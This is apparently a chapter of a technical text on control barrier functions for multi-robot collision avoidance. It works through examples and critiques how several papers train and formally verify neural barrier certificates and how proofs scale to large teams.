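Most of the reachability proofs above cover only a few seconds. A barrier function removes that time limit, but someone has to find a suitable one and, if it is a trained neural network, prove that it meets the condition.

### The three conditions

A function B of the joint state is a valid barrier function for a policy if it satisfies:

- the start condition: B(x) ≥ 0 at every allowed starting state;
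- the danger condition: B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state;
- the flow condition: dB/dt ≥ −κ·B(x) wherever B(x) ≥ 0, for some constant κ > 0.

Here dB/dt is the rate at which B changes as the team moves under its policy. The flow condition lets B fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero.

To see why this keeps the team safe, multiply B by e^(κt). The product changes at the rate e^(κt)·(dB/dt + κB), which cannot be negative while the flow condition holds. The product therefore never falls, which means that

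B(x(t)) ≥ B(x(0))·e^(−κt).

With κ = 1 per second, B can drop from 1 to 0.37 in one second and to 0.14 in two, but it never reaches zero. B would have to pass through zero to become negative, so a team that starts with B above zero keeps it there. By the danger condition, the team then never enters an unsafe state.

A team that starts at B = 0 can leave the region B ≥ 0 even if the flow condition holds on the boundary. For example, suppose a point moves along a line at constant nonzero speed and B(x) = −x². The only state with B ≥ 0 is x = 0. The slope of B is zero there, so the flow condition holds, yet the point leaves immediately. Requiring the flow condition to hold slightly beyond the boundary as well rules out such cases.

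For a discrete-time model, the flow condition becomes B(F(x)) ≥ λB(x), as in the section on smoothness, and safety follows by induction.

### A barrier for two robots by hand

Suppose each disc robot can set its velocity directly, and try B = h, the gap between the two robots. Let n be the vector of length 1 that points from robot 2 to robot 1, and let u_1 and u_2 be the velocities they command. The gap changes at the rate n·(u_1 − u_2), so the flow condition is

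n·(u_1 − u_2) ≥ −κh.

The robots may close the gap at a speed of at most κh. If they split this limit equally, each may approach the other at up to κh/2, which is 0.3 metres per second for κ = 1 and a gap of 0.6 metres. If both robots stay within their limits, the flow condition holds in every state. The start condition holds if the robots don't overlap at the start, and the danger condition holds because "unsafe" means h < 0. So h is a valid barrier function for any pair of policies that keep both robots within these limits.

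The argument also works for ten robots. Each robot has to respect nine caps at once, one for each neighbour, and standing still satisfies all of them. Using a separate barrier function for each pair also avoids the kinks in the team score.

The argument can fail if the robots' speed is limited and one of them doesn't cooperate. Suppose a person drives robot 2 towards robot 1 at 2 metres per second, and robot 1 can retreat at only 1 metre per second. The gap then shrinks by at least 1 metre per second whatever robot 1 does, so with κ = 1 the flow condition fails at every gap below 1 metre.

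### Why braking limits call for a different function

Most real robots can't change their velocity instantly. If they command accelerations, the velocities v_1 and v_2 become part of the state, and the gap changes at the rate n·(v_1 − v_2), which no command can alter immediately. The two robots from the first section drive at each other with a closing speed of 4 metres per second, and each can brake at 1 metre per second squared. At a gap of 1 metre, the flow condition with κ = 1 fails because it allows a closing speed of only 1 metre per second. With a larger κ, the condition still fails, but at smaller gaps. From a gap of 1 metre at 4 metres per second, the robots are certain to collide even though the score is positive, so no policy can make the plain gap a valid barrier function.

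The remedy is to subtract the distance the robots need to stop. Let w be their closing speed, or zero if they are moving apart, and let a be the greatest acceleration of each robot. Together they can reduce w at the rate 2a, so they need a distance of w²/(4a), and the new function is

B(x) = h(x) − w²/(4a).

For the pair above, B = 1 − 4 = −3, which correctly marks the state as lost. B is never larger than h, so the danger condition holds. To check the flow condition, suppose both robots accelerate directly away from each other as hard as they can. The gap shrinks at the rate w, and the stopping distance shrinks at the rate (2w/4a)·2a = w, so B stays constant. If the robots are also moving sideways past each other, their closing speed falls faster and B rises. B is smooth enough for methods that use gradients because it depends on w², which, unlike w, has no kink where the robots stop approaching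 each other.

This function is valid for a pair of robots, but not for a larger team. Suppose robot 1 stands still while robots 2 and 3 approach it from opposite sides at 2 metres per second, each with a gap of 1 metre. For both pairs, B = 1 − 4/4 = 0, so each pair on its own could avoid a collision. But robot 1 can't back away from both robots at once. They need 2 metres each to stop, or 4 in total, and the two gaps add up to only 2, so a collision is unavoidable.

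### What training on samples leaves unproved

For vehicles with more complicated dynamics, a designer may not find a formula like the one above. *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed training a barrier network alongside the policy. The paper describes its method as the first to do this for teams. Each agent i has its own barrier function B_i, which takes the agent's state and the states of the neighbours it observes.

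The training loss contains one penalty for each barrier condition. For the flow condition, the penalty at a sampled state is

max(0, 0.01 − dB_i/dt − κB_i),

which is zero only if the condition holds with a margin of at least 0.01. The rate dB_i/dt depends on how the neighbours move as well as on the agent's own command. Qin and colleagues estimate it from the change in B_i between one simulation step and the next. They alternate between running the current policies to collect new states and adjusting both networks, so that the samples come from situations the latest policies produce.

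Qin and colleagues prove that a team of any size is safe, without a central controller, if every agent's barrier function meets its conditions at every possible state and observation. However, an agent's flow condition can fail if a neighbour moves in a way that training did not cover.

Qin and colleagues do not prove that the trained networks meet the conditions. A loss of zero shows only that the conditions hold at the sampled states. A covering argument could extend this to nearby states, but it needs a Lipschitz constant for the flow condition. If that constant were 4, a margin of 0.01 would cover only states within 0.0025 of each sample. They instead give a statistical bound for new trajectories from the training distribution. They acknowledge that this bound does not directly cover the trajectories the finished policies produce, although they argue that the difference becomes negligible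 once training converges. They also say they can't guarantee complete safety.

They trained eight agents and copied the networks to teams of up to 1,024, which still had low collision rates. Their main measure, the safety rate, is the average share of time that an agent spends outside the dangerous set. This average can hide short collisions. If two of 32 agents overlap for ten steps in a run of 7,000, the safety rate is still 99.99%.

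### Does a safe command exist, and does the policy choose it?

Verifying a fixed policy requires proving that the command it gives satisfies the flow condition, while verifying a control barrier function only requires proving that some permitted command does. The three methods below verify control barrier functions. Their proofs are easier because they don't involve the policy network, but they don't show that the policy is safe.

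*Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a small aircraft has to avoid a tree trunk. The barrier network passed the paper's check. At one state, where the barrier value B was 0.0033, B would rise slowly if the aircraft applied no control, so a safe command existed. The controller used in training instead issued a command that made B fall at a rate of 1.30. A proof that covers this aircraft therefore requires a runtime filter that replaces such commands.

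### Enumerating the pieces of a ReLU barrier

A ReLU network is linear on each region where the same units are active, so its graph consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks. The gradient is constant on each piece, which makes the flow condition comparatively easy to check there. The kinks cover no area, so a random sample would almost never land on one, but they can make a barrier function invalid.

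Zhang and colleagues show this with two state variables and a command u of any size:

dx_1/dt = x_1 + u, dx_2/dt = −x_1 + 5x_2, B(x) = 1 − |x_1| − |x_2|.

The region where B ≥ 0 is a diamond. At every point on its four sides between the corners, some command keeps the state from leaving. Near the top corner, where x_1 = 0 and x_2 = 1, a state on the right side has to be pushed left at a rate of at least 5, and a state on the left side has to be pushed right at about the same rate. These commands drive the state into the corner, where x_2 is rising at a rate of 5. No command can stop that rise, because u acts only on x_1. A verifier that checked the gradient wherever it exists would approve this function, even though every state in the diamond with x_2 above 0.2 eventually leaves.

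Their own method has three steps. It only has to check the boundary B = 0, since the state can't leave the safe region without crossing it.

1. Cut the state space into boxes and compute upper and lower bounds on B in each. Keep the boxes that might contain part of the boundary.
2. In each remaining box, use interval bounds to find the units that could be either on or off. Then use linear programs to find which on-off patterns really occur on the boundary, and which of them meet there.
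3. For each pattern, search for a boundary state that is unsafe or from which every permitted command makes B fall. Where patterns meet, a command counts as safe only if B doesn't fall on one of the adjoining pieces and the state moves along or into that piece.

The barrier function may have kinks, but the method needs exact equations of motion in which the command enters linearly. In general, the searches in the last step are nonlinear programs, which may have several local optima, so the answer is exact only if the solver misses no violation.

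| System | State variables | Hidden layers of the barrier network | Patterns on the boundary | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux, a standard polynomial test | 2 | 2 of 512 units | 1,150 | 620 s |
| Aircraft avoiding a tree trunk | 3 | 2 of 64 units | 6,545 | 11,749 s |
| Spacecraft approaching a satellite | 6 | 3 of 32 units | 207,405 | 13,906 s |
| Eight-variable test system | 8 | 1 of 16 units | 37 | 35 s |

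Listing the patterns takes most of the time, and for the aircraft it took all but 18 seconds of more than three hours. The last row shows that eight variables are manageable if the network is very small. The method accepted all the fully trained barrier networks and rejected two that Zhang and colleagues had stopped training after three and five passes through the data.

The general-purpose solver dReal, which uses the δ-tolerant approach of Gao and colleagues, was slightly faster than the enumeration method on a Darboux network with 20 units. With 64 units, the enumeration method took two seconds, while dReal had not finished after three hours.

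### Linear bounds on products

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does not require listing activation patterns, so it can also verify networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh. The method applies branch and bound to the flow condition, computing linear bounds over each small cell.

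Ordinary bound propagation is not enough for this, because dB/dt is the gradient of B multiplied by the velocity of the state, and both vary within the cell. The gradient is itself a product of the slopes of the network's layers. For each product, Vertovec and colleagues use a McCormick relaxation. Suppose y lies between y_L and y_U, and z lies between z_L and z_U. Neither y − y_L nor z − z_L can be negative, so their product can't be negative either. Multiplying out gives

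yz ≥ y_L·z + z_L·y − y_L·z_L,

which is a linear lower bound on yz. The upper limits give a second lower bound in the same way.

For example, let y be a slope of B between 1 and 2, and let z be a velocity between −1 and 1. The two lower bounds on the product yz are z − y + 1 and 2z + y − 2. At the midpoint, where y = 1.5 and z = 0, the product is 0 and both bounds equal −0.5. This error of 0.5 is the largest possible if the verifier uses the better bound at each point. Halving both ranges reduces the largest error to a quarter, which is why splitting cells works well.

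The method handles the dynamics by replacing them with their tangent at one point of the cell and adding a bound on the error. The error formula requires the dynamics to be twice continuously differentiable, though a Lipschitz constant can supply a bound if the equations have no simple formula. For each cell, the verifier has four possible outcomes:

- B is negative throughout, so the flow condition does not apply;
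- the lower bounds prove the flow condition;
- the upper bounds reveal a violation, which proves that B is not a valid barrier function;
- the bounds settle nothing, and the verifier cuts the cell across its longest edge and tries again.

Cells in the unsafe region only need a proof that B is negative.

The new method proved all six barrier networks correct, taking between 1.7 seconds and 36 minutes each on a desktop computer with a modest graphics card. The slowest proof required checking about three million cells. The largest network, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, took 145 seconds. dReal proved two of the six, in 635 and 1,820 seconds, compared with 1.7 and 5.8 seconds for the new method. The test systems were small, and included a cart balancing a pole, which has four state variables.

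Most of the splitting occurred where B or the flow condition was close to zero. If the flow condition reaches exactly zero, the splitting may never end. The braking function above has this problem, because even the hardest braking only just stops B from falling at its boundary. A designer could calculate B for weaker brakes than the robots have, which would leave some margin while the robots are closing in.

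None of these tests involved multiple agents. But a pair of robots on a flat floor has four relative coordinates, as many variables as the cart and pole, so this method seems able to verify a control barrier function for the pair.

### Building the barrier from cells

Strong and colleagues, whose corner check appeared in the section on smoothness, construct a barrier function that satisfies the conditions, so they have no trained network to check afterwards. An optimiser chooses the function's values at the corners of the cells, with the barrier conditions as hard constraints, whereas training a network's weights normally only penalises violations. Like any function that is linear on each cell, the result can be written as a ReLU network.

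The method uses the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics and a set of single steps, each consisting of a state, a command and the next state. It doesn't need equations of motion. The barrier function B can have kinks because the flow condition compares its values at the start and end of each step and uses no gradient. For the same reason, the proof covers only whole time steps, not the times between them.

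The factor λ in the flow condition can differ from cell to cell. The optimiser chooses both λ and B, so the constraint contains their product and the problem is not convex. Strong and colleagues instead solve a series of convex problems, each of which replaces the product with an overestimate. They first allow each corner to violate its constraint by some amount, then reduce these amounts until all are zero. B is then valid, and further rounds enlarge the safe region while keeping B valid.

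The search can fail because it is only guaranteed to reach a local optimum. It may stop with some violations remaining, or find a valid function whose safe region is empty. The margin at the corners also restricts what the method can find, because it requires every state on the boundary to move strictly inward at the next step. This again rules out the full safe region of the braking function.

For a nonlinear system with two state variables, the researchers used a grid of 10,201 states. They found a valid barrier function after 12 rounds, then spent another 66 enlarging its safe region. A round typically took between one and 110 seconds, depending on the amount of data. With four variables, a grid with the same spacing would need about 100 million states. Dividing the space into cells also becomes difficult beyond about six dimensions, although newer algorithms have reached 17.

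### Retraining on counterexamples

When a verifier finds a state where a barrier network violates the required conditions, engineers can add that state to the training set with the correct answer, retrain the network and run the verifier again. If the verifier eventually finds no violation in the whole region, the final network is proved correct in that region. This may never happen, because retraining can fix one violation and create another.

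Zhang, Li and colleagues, in *Learning Verified Safe Neural Network Controllers for Multi-Agent Path Finding*, presented a version for drone teams at the AAAI conference in 2025. They call it VSMANC. All the drones share one policy network and one barrier network, which takes a drone's position and a grid showing which nearby cells are occupied. The barrier network is too complicated for their verifier, Marabou, so they train a smaller ReLU network to copy it and verify the copy. Marabou checks whether the copy is

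- non-negative at the starting positions;
- negative in the danger zone, which consists of all positions within a set distance of another drone or an obstacle;
- non-negative everywhere outside the danger zone.

This list can't include the flow condition, because VSMANC assumes that the equations of motion are unknown. Marabou therefore checks where B is positive and negative, but not whether the drones can stay where it is positive. Distance minus the danger threshold would have essentially the same signs as B, but it is not a valid barrier function for vehicles with limited braking. The simulated drones are controlled by acceleration commands, and the barrier network receives no velocities, so it can't subtract a stopping distance. A wide danger zone may leave enough room to brake, but Marabou doesn't check this.

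As written, the conditions in the list are also impossible for any continuous function B to satisfy. The danger zone includes its own edge, so B must be negative on the edge and non-negative at points arbitrarily close to it. A workable check would leave a gap between the danger zone and the region where B must be non-negative.

Even if verification fully succeeded, the result would apply only to the copy. The researchers compared the copy with the original on 100 random states using the F1 score, which combines the share of violations the copy detects with the share of its alarms that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect copy. Their best design scored 0.69, and they concede that copying loses some rigour. The counterexamples are still useful for retraining the original network, because the correct sign at a state depends only on which region the state is in.

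The verification covers a single network that all the drones share, so the number of drones doesn't affect it. The number does matter in the simulations, where VSMANC had a higher safety rate than five other methods in teams of 8 to 64 drones. With 32 drones, the rate was 0.99, compared with 0.90 or 0.91 without the retraining. Runs on two of the three maps lasted about 75 steps, so at that rate the 32 drones spent about 24 of their combined 2,400 steps in the danger zone.

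Retraining on counterexamples found by verification also improved safety more than retraining on violations found by random sampling. In one comparison, retraining on Marabou's counterexamples raised the safety rate from 0.954 after the first round to 0.995 after the fifth. With randomly found violations, the rate rose from 0.947 to 0.962. The researchers report these rates for each round, but they do not report a round in which Marabou found no counterexample.

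In a simulated outdoor flight with ten drones, VSMANC completed all 20 trials without a collision, and the method of Qin and colleagues completed 18. By the clean-record formula, 20 collision-free trials are compatible with a collision rate of up to 14%, so this test is too small to show which method is safer.

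## How can a proof for a few agents cover many?

The largest barrier proof in the previous section involved eight state variables. Two disc robots controlled by acceleration already have eight between them, and ten have 40. Checking each pair separately is not enough, because a robot between two others may be able to avoid either one alone but not both. A proof for teams of any size therefore needs a barrier function whose value for agent i, B_i, depends only on agent i and all the agents within a sensing radius R. The team is in its safe region when every B_i is non-negative.

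### When a neighbour comes into range

Such a function can jump when neighbours appear or leave. Suppose a disc robot computes the braking function from the previous section for every robot it can see and sets B_i to the lowest value, or to 1 when it sees nobody. It can see across gaps of up to 3 metres. Another robot comes into view, closing at 4 metres per second. The two need 4 metres to stop, so B_i drops at once from 1 to 3 − 4 = −1. The flow condition held at every moment up to the drop, but it limits only how fast B_i may fall and doesn't prevent jumps.

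Part of the problem is that the sensing range is too short for the speed, and no choice of function can fix that. But a longer range doesn't stop the function from jumping. With a range of 4.5 metres, B_i still drops from 1 to 0.5. This drop is harmless by itself, but a proof would have to check that no possible arrival takes B_i below zero.

### Graph control barrier functions

In GCBF+, the training framework introduced in the first section, Zhang and colleagues remove the jump by restricting which functions they allow. They assume that R is large enough for agents to avoid whatever they sense. All agents share one continuously differentiable function, called a graph control barrier function. Besides the flow condition, it must meet two conditions at the edge of the sensing range:

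- leaving out neighbours at distance R or more does not change B_i;
- the slope of B_i with respect to the state of any such neighbour is zero.

A weight that fades with distance can satisfy both. For two agents whose centres are a distance d apart, let

w(d) = (1 − d²/R²)² if d < R, and 0 otherwise.

At d = R, both w and its slope are zero. The simpler weight 1 − d/R also reaches zero there, but with a slope of −1/R, so it fails the second condition. For the disc robots, we can now define

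B_i(x) = w(2r) − Σ w(d_ij), summing over the neighbours j of robot i.

If B_i is non-negative, no single weight exceeds w(2r). The weight falls with distance, so every neighbour's centre is at least 2r from robot i's centre and no robot overlaps robot i. If the robots set their velocities directly, standing still keeps every B_i constant, so a safe command always exists. The formula works for any number of robots, but it can require more space than is needed to avoid a collision. With r = 0.2 metres and R = 2 metres, a single neighbour may come close enough to touch robot i, but two neighbours at equal distances must both keep their centres at least 1.13 metres from robot i's centre.

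Lemma 1 of GCBF+ states that B_i changes smoothly over time even though the list of neighbours changes. While the list stays the same, this follows from the chain rule. An agent that joins or leaves the list does so at distance R. The first condition then makes the value of B_i the same with and without that agent, and the second makes the agent's contribution to the rate of change zero. Value and rate therefore match on both sides of the change. (The published proof sets the rate itself to zero at that moment, which is not true in general, since the other neighbours are still moving. Matching rates are enough for the lemma.)

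The lemma depends on the length of the list. A function takes a fixed number of inputs, so Zhang and colleagues use only the M nearest nodes, including the agent itself. They set M to the largest number that can fit within the sensing radius without a collision. With a smaller M, a closer agent could displace another from the list while that other agent was still well inside R, and B_i could jump again.

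Theorem 1 covers teams of every size. Suppose the function meets all its conditions for every team size, and that no agents are in collision when every B_i is non-negative. Then a team that starts with every B_i non-negative, and whose commands satisfy the flow condition, never has a collision. The proof splits time into intervals at each change of neighbours. The usual barrier argument keeps every B_i non-negative within each interval, and Lemma 1 shows that they stay non-negative when neighbours change.

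*Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (Zhang, Garg and Fan, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, proved safety only for a given number of agents. It padded the barrier function's input to a length that depended on the number of agents, so a function defined for 16 agents was not defined for 1,000, although the trained network could still run on both.

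The newer theorem has a gap in how it handles obstacles. Agents sense them with lidar, which measures the distance to the first surface along each of a fan of laser beams, and GCBF+ treats the point where a beam lands as another neighbour. The proof assumes that neighbours move continuously. But when a beam moves past the corner of a wall, its landing point disappears or jumps to a more distant surface, and this can happen well inside R.

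### How many agents does the local condition involve?

The hypothesis of Theorem 1 already covers teams of every size, so the theorem does not turn a proof about eight agents into a proof about a thousand. The hypothesis is manageable because only agents within 2R of agent i can affect how fast B_i changes. That rate depends on how agent i's neighbours move, and each neighbour's command depends on its own neighbours.

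The size of the check therefore depends on how many agents fit within 2R. The GCBF+ experiments use R = 0.5 and r = 0.05. By area, a flat floor has room for at most 120 other agents within R of a given agent and 440 within 2R. Each agent adds four relative coordinates, so 440 agents add 1,760, whereas the largest closed-loop system in the 2026 competition had 12 state variables. A designer could prove the condition only for sparse neighbourhoods, but would then have to show that the team never becomes more crowded than that.

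Training on eight agents doesn't produce such crowds either. Zhang and colleagues place the agents at random in a square four units wide, where an agent has on average about 0.3 others in range and can never have more than seven. In their densest test with acceleration-controlled agents on a flat floor, 1,024 agents share a square eight units wide, and an agent starts with about 12 others in range.

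### What the trained GCBF+ network satisfies

GCBF+ was trained with eight agents and tested with more than 1,000. Its safety rate, the share of agents that finish a run without a collision, stayed above 80% in these tests. At 80%, about 200 of 1,024 agents would collide. This measure is stricter than the time average used by Qin and colleagues. In sparser areas with 128 obstacles, more than 98% of the 1,024 agents reached their goals without a collision. The researchers also flew six small Crazyflie drones through 32 position swaps with no collisions. By the clean-record formula, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 9% per swap.

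If all the theorem's conditions held, no agent would ever collide. So the collisions in the crowded tests mean that the network violates its conditions somewhere, some runs start outside the safe region, or the simulator's time steps are too long for a proof about continuous time. We can't tell which from the safety rates alone.

There is good reason to doubt that the trained network guarantees safety. Its training loss, like that of Qin and colleagues, covers only sampled states. At those states, it adds a penalty whenever the flow condition fails or holds by less than 0.02. For most types of agent, a state counts as safe if the current policy can run from it for 32 steps, about one second, without a collision. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that formally verifying the trained networks would be "difficult, if not impossible".

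The evidence for the two edge conditions is also only empirical. The network combines information about an agent's neighbours using attention weights, which it computes with the softmax formula

w_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ exp(s_ik), summing over all neighbours k,

where s_ij is a learned score for neighbour j. Zhang and colleagues plotted these weights against distance for a number of runs and found that they approached zero near R, although nothing in the loss required this. They take this as satisfying the conditions. But an exponential is never zero, so a softmax weight is always positive and can meet the conditions only approximately.

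Even a small remaining weight can make B_i jump. Suppose an agent senses two nodes, and one scores 5 lower than the other. The lower-scoring node has a weight of about 0.0067, which shifts to the other node as soon as the lower-scoring one leaves the sensing range. If the two nodes' features are 3 units apart and the final layers have a Lipschitz constant of 10, B_i can jump by as much as 0.2, ten times the training margin. A designer could avoid this by multiplying each exponential by the fading weight w(d) before dividing by the sum. The edge conditions would then hold exactly, as long as at least one node, such as the one GCBF+ adds for the agent's goal, always keeps a positive weight.

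### Certificates that depend on each other

In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) include a verifier in the training loop and retrain on the counterexamples it finds. In their task, each agent must reach a goal region and stay there without entering an unsafe region. Each agent has a barrier function B_i, which depends on its own state and its neighbours' states, and a Lyapunov function V_i, which depends only on its own state. V_i is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, so the agent reaches its goal if V_i shrinks to zero.

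The conditions link each agent's functions to those of its neighbours:

dB_i/dt ≥ Σ μ_ij·B_j and dV_i/dt ≤ Σ λ_ij·V_j,

where each sum includes agent i and its current neighbours. The coefficients form two coupling matrices. Those that link different agents must be zero or positive. The matrix of λ values must also be stable, which means that quantities changing at exactly the permitted rates would all die away.

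The first condition keeps the team safe by preventing any B_i from becoming negative. When some B_i first reaches zero, the others are still non-negative and so are their coefficients, so the right-hand side is at least zero and B_i is not falling. Zhou and colleagues make this argument rigorous by comparing the barrier values with a linear system whose solutions cannot become negative.

The coupling gives agents more freedom on the way to their goals. If two robots have λ_11 = λ_22 = −1 and λ_12 = λ_21 = 0.5, with V_1 = 1 and V_2 = 4, then V_1 may rise at a rate of up to −1 + 2 = 1, so robot 1 can back away from its goal to let robot 2 pass. The sum V_1 + V_2 still shrinks, because adding the two conditions shows that its rate of change is at most −0.5·(V_1 + V_2).

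The coupling has the opposite effect for safety. With the same coefficients, if B_1 = 0.1 and B_2 = 2, the condition forces B_1 to rise at a rate of at least −0.1 + 1 = 0.9. Without the coupling, B_1 could fall at a rate of 0.1. Every B_j is non-negative inside the safe region, so the extra terms can only make the condition harder to meet. The same safety result would be easier to prove with those terms set to zero. The barrier functions allow for cooperation because they take the neighbours' states as input, and the matrix adds nothing to that.

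No continuous function can meet the conditions on the sign of B_i at the edge of the unsafe region. The VSMANC conditions in the previous section have the same fault.

### Jumps in the list of neighbours

When a neighbour enters or leaves, the sums gain or lose its terms. The proof about reaching goals still holds, because V_i depends only on the agent's own state and so cannot jump, and losing a neighbour only removes a non-negative term from the upper bound on V_i's rate of change.

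The safety proof is more vulnerable, because B_i takes the neighbours' states as input. Zhou and colleagues fill any empty place in that input with a constant. When a neighbour crosses the sensing radius, its actual state replaces the constant, and B_i might jump from 0.2 to −0.1. Their proof assumes that B_i follows its rate of change without jumps, and their definition has no counterpart to the two edge conditions of GCBF+.

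Zhou and colleagues limit the number of neighbours because communication is limited, so a closer agent can displace a neighbour that is still well inside the sensing radius. In addition to meeting the edge conditions, the weights would have to fade as a neighbour came close to being displaced.

In one of their experiments, a leader and three followers crossed a field with three round obstacles. Each robot could sense up to 2 metres. Two of the six pairs were exactly 2 metres apart in the intended formation, so tiny movements could take them in and out of each other's sensing range. The simulated robots reached their goals without a collision. They stayed at least 0.27 metres from obstacles on average with a network design that represented the robots and obstacles as a graph, compared with about 0.1 metres with the two other designs tested.

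The second experiment uses a platoon, a line of vehicles in which one sets the pace and three follow. The vehicles keep their order, so the problem doesn't arise if each controller always reads the same vehicles. The average time to collision, which measures how soon two vehicles would meet if they kept their current speeds, was 27.9 with the certificates and 27.4 with the original controller. The improvement is small, and an average can hide a brief close call. The error in following the desired speed rose from 0.38 to 0.43.

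Zhou and colleagues report a single time for training and verification together, and only for platoons. They used Marabou, the same verifier as VSMANC.

| Following vehicles | Trained and verified from scratch | Reusing the result for three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,223 s | 2,223 s |
| 6 | 7,207 s | not reported |
| 30 | timed out | 2,223 s |
| 300 | timed out | 2,223 s |

Doubling the platoon from three vehicles to six more than tripled the time. The last column repeats the time for three vehicles, so the figure for 300 is valid only if the proof for three also holds for 300.

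### When can agents reuse a proof?

Under the reuse theorem, a new system can use the controllers and certificates of a verified one. Each new agent must correspond to a different verified agent, with the same dynamics and with matching neighbours in every state. The new system therefore can't have more agents than the verified one, so the theorem as written doesn't extend a proof for three vehicles to 300.

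The theorem even excludes some smaller teams. If we remove one robot from the team of four, the remaining three no longer have matching neighbours in any state where the missing robot would have been in range. The theorem also doesn't cover a platoon of cars that includes a truck, because the truck's dynamics differ. It does cover a relabelled copy of the same team, or a self-contained part of one, such as the front half of a platoon in which each vehicle reacts only to the one ahead.

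To cover larger teams, a theorem would have to let many new agents correspond to the same verified agent, which can work for safety. Suppose each vehicle reads only the state of the one ahead, and a verifier has proved the barrier condition for a follower whatever that state is. That result then applies to each of vehicles 2 to 300, and the argument about the first moment some B_i reaches zero works for any number of vehicles. In the experiment, however, every vehicle shares its state with all the others, so a designer would have to show that vehicle 200 has the same inputs as one of the three verified vehicles before reusing the proof.

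Reaching goals is harder, because stability depends on the whole matrix. Suppose each vehicle responds to the one ahead and the one behind, with λ_ii = −1 and a coefficient of 0.6 for each neighbour. For n vehicles, the slowest part of the response changes at the rate

−1 + 1.2·cos(π/(n + 1)).

This value is −0.15 for three vehicles and −0.03 for four, so both platoons pass. For five vehicles it is +0.04, so the proof fails, even though every vehicle's condition has the same form. A platoon of five might still reach its goal, but the three-vehicle certificate doesn't prove that it will.

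### Assumptions about the other agents

Zhou and colleagues split the verification into one query per agent, and each query includes only that agent's controller. But B_i depends on the neighbours' positions, so its rate of change depends on how they move, and therefore on their controllers. The query for agent i is sound only if it includes those controllers or makes an assumption about what they do.

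Assume-guarantee reasoning, a technique from software verification, makes such assumptions explicit. For each agent, we prove a guarantee about its behavior that holds if certain assumptions about the other agents hold. We then prove that the guarantees together imply all the assumptions.

Two disc robots that can move directly to a new position at each step will never touch if each moves no further than a quarter of the current gap h between them. Together they can reduce the gap by at most h/2, so at least h/2 is left. A verifier can check this limit for one robot's network without modelling the other robot. If every robot in a larger team moves no further than a quarter of the gap to its nearest neighbour, the same argument works for every pair. When all the robots run the same network, a single check covers a team of any size, as long as the check includes every arrangement of neighbours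 that the network can receive as input.

These guarantees are unconditional. Many real ones aren't, because an agent may be able to stop in time only if the others also behave well, and then the reasoning can become circular. Suppose we prove two statements about robots approaching a crossing:

- robot 1 stops if robot 2 stops;
- robot 2 stops if robot 1 stops.

Both statements are true of two robots that never stop, so they don't rule out a collision.

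The solution is to make each guarantee depend only on what happened earlier. Suppose we prove that if both robots have kept their guarantees up to step t, each will also keep its guarantee at step t + 1. If both keep their guarantees at the first step, then by induction they always do. The safety argument for coupled barrier functions is similar. We take the first moment when any B_i reaches zero and use the fact that all of them were non-negative until then.

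Induction doesn't help with a guarantee that something will eventually happen. Suppose two robots meet at a doorway, and each is guaranteed to go through eventually if the other goes first. If both wait forever, both guarantees hold, and no step violates either one. A proof that agents reach their goals therefore needs some measure of the team's progress, which in Zhou and colleagues' method comes from the stable matrix. GCBF+ has no such measure. A smaller share of its agents reach their goals in denser crowds, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that deadlocks are one reason.

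The GCBF+ experiments also show what happens when an assumption is wrong. The experiments included model predictive control, which plans a short distance ahead at every step and, in this case, assumed that neighbours would keep a constant velocity. Its success rate dropped sharply as teams grew, especially when agents could change velocity instantly. GCBF+ instead assumes that every other agent follows the policy used in training, an assumption that a human driver or another manufacturer's robot would violate. In one test, a person moved an extra drone among the Crazyflies and there were no collisions, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

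Stricter guarantees reduce this reliance on the other agents, but they can slow the team down. Zhang and colleagues tested hand-written barrier functions in which each agent of a pair supplies half of the rate the flow condition requires. With a cautious setting, these agents were about as safe as those trained with GCBF+, but far fewer reached their goals. Another version, for acceleration-controlled agents, has the same safe-region boundary as the braking function in the previous section and brakes as hard as possible whenever no command satisfies every condition. Its safety rate was close to 100%, but many agents did not reach their goals.

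### Using symmetry to check fewer states

If we move every robot two metres east or turn the whole team by 90 degrees, the distances between the robots stay the same. Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas (2025), in *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions*, build this symmetry into the networks. Their barrier function is invariant, meaning it gives the same value after any such shift or turn. Their policy is equivariant, meaning its commands turn with the team.

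Bousias and colleagues prove that if the dynamics have the same symmetry, a flow condition that holds at one joint state also holds at every shifted or turned copy of that state. A turned team follows the turned version of the original path, and the barrier function has the same value on both paths at every moment, so it also changes at the same rate. Goals and obstacles must turn with the team, and for quadrotors the result covers only turns about a vertical axis, because gravity always points down.

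In the grid calculation for three robots in the section on smoothness, eight relative coordinates required 10^16 points and more than 300 years. Relative coordinates already account for shifting all the robots together. If rotating them together makes no difference either, one coordinate drops out, which leaves 10^14 points and about three years. If the three robots are also identical, the verifier can treat all six ways of labelling them as one case and finish in about six months. But each additional robot still adds four coordinates, so the problem keeps growing even with these symmetries.

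The symmetry is exact for any network weights because each agent expresses its neighbours' states relative to its own position and heading, passes them through an ordinary network and converts the output back. But the flow condition is only a penalty on sampled states, as in GCBF+. In simulations with 8 or 16 quadrotors, both methods avoided all collisions. With 64, 98.8% of quadrotors avoided every collision using this method, compared with 96.5% using GCBF+. With 512 in the same space, the rate for GCBF+ fell to 77.8%.

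Bousias and colleagues also argue that a designer loses nothing by considering only invariant barrier functions, because averaging any valid barrier function over all its rotated copies gives a valid invariant one. This holds for rotations if the policy is equivariant and the flow condition has the linear form dB/dt ≥ −κB. The average may not be valid if different copies need different commands to stay safe.

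Some symmetries of the gaps are bad to impose on the policy. Mirroring the robots' positions leaves all the gaps unchanged, but it turns "swerve to your own right" into "swerve to your own left". If two robots meet exactly head-on, their situation is its own mirror image, so a policy with mirror symmetry cannot command any sideways movement. Bousias and colleagues use only shifts and turns, which still allow every robot to keep right.

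## What happens when the safety condition is not smooth?

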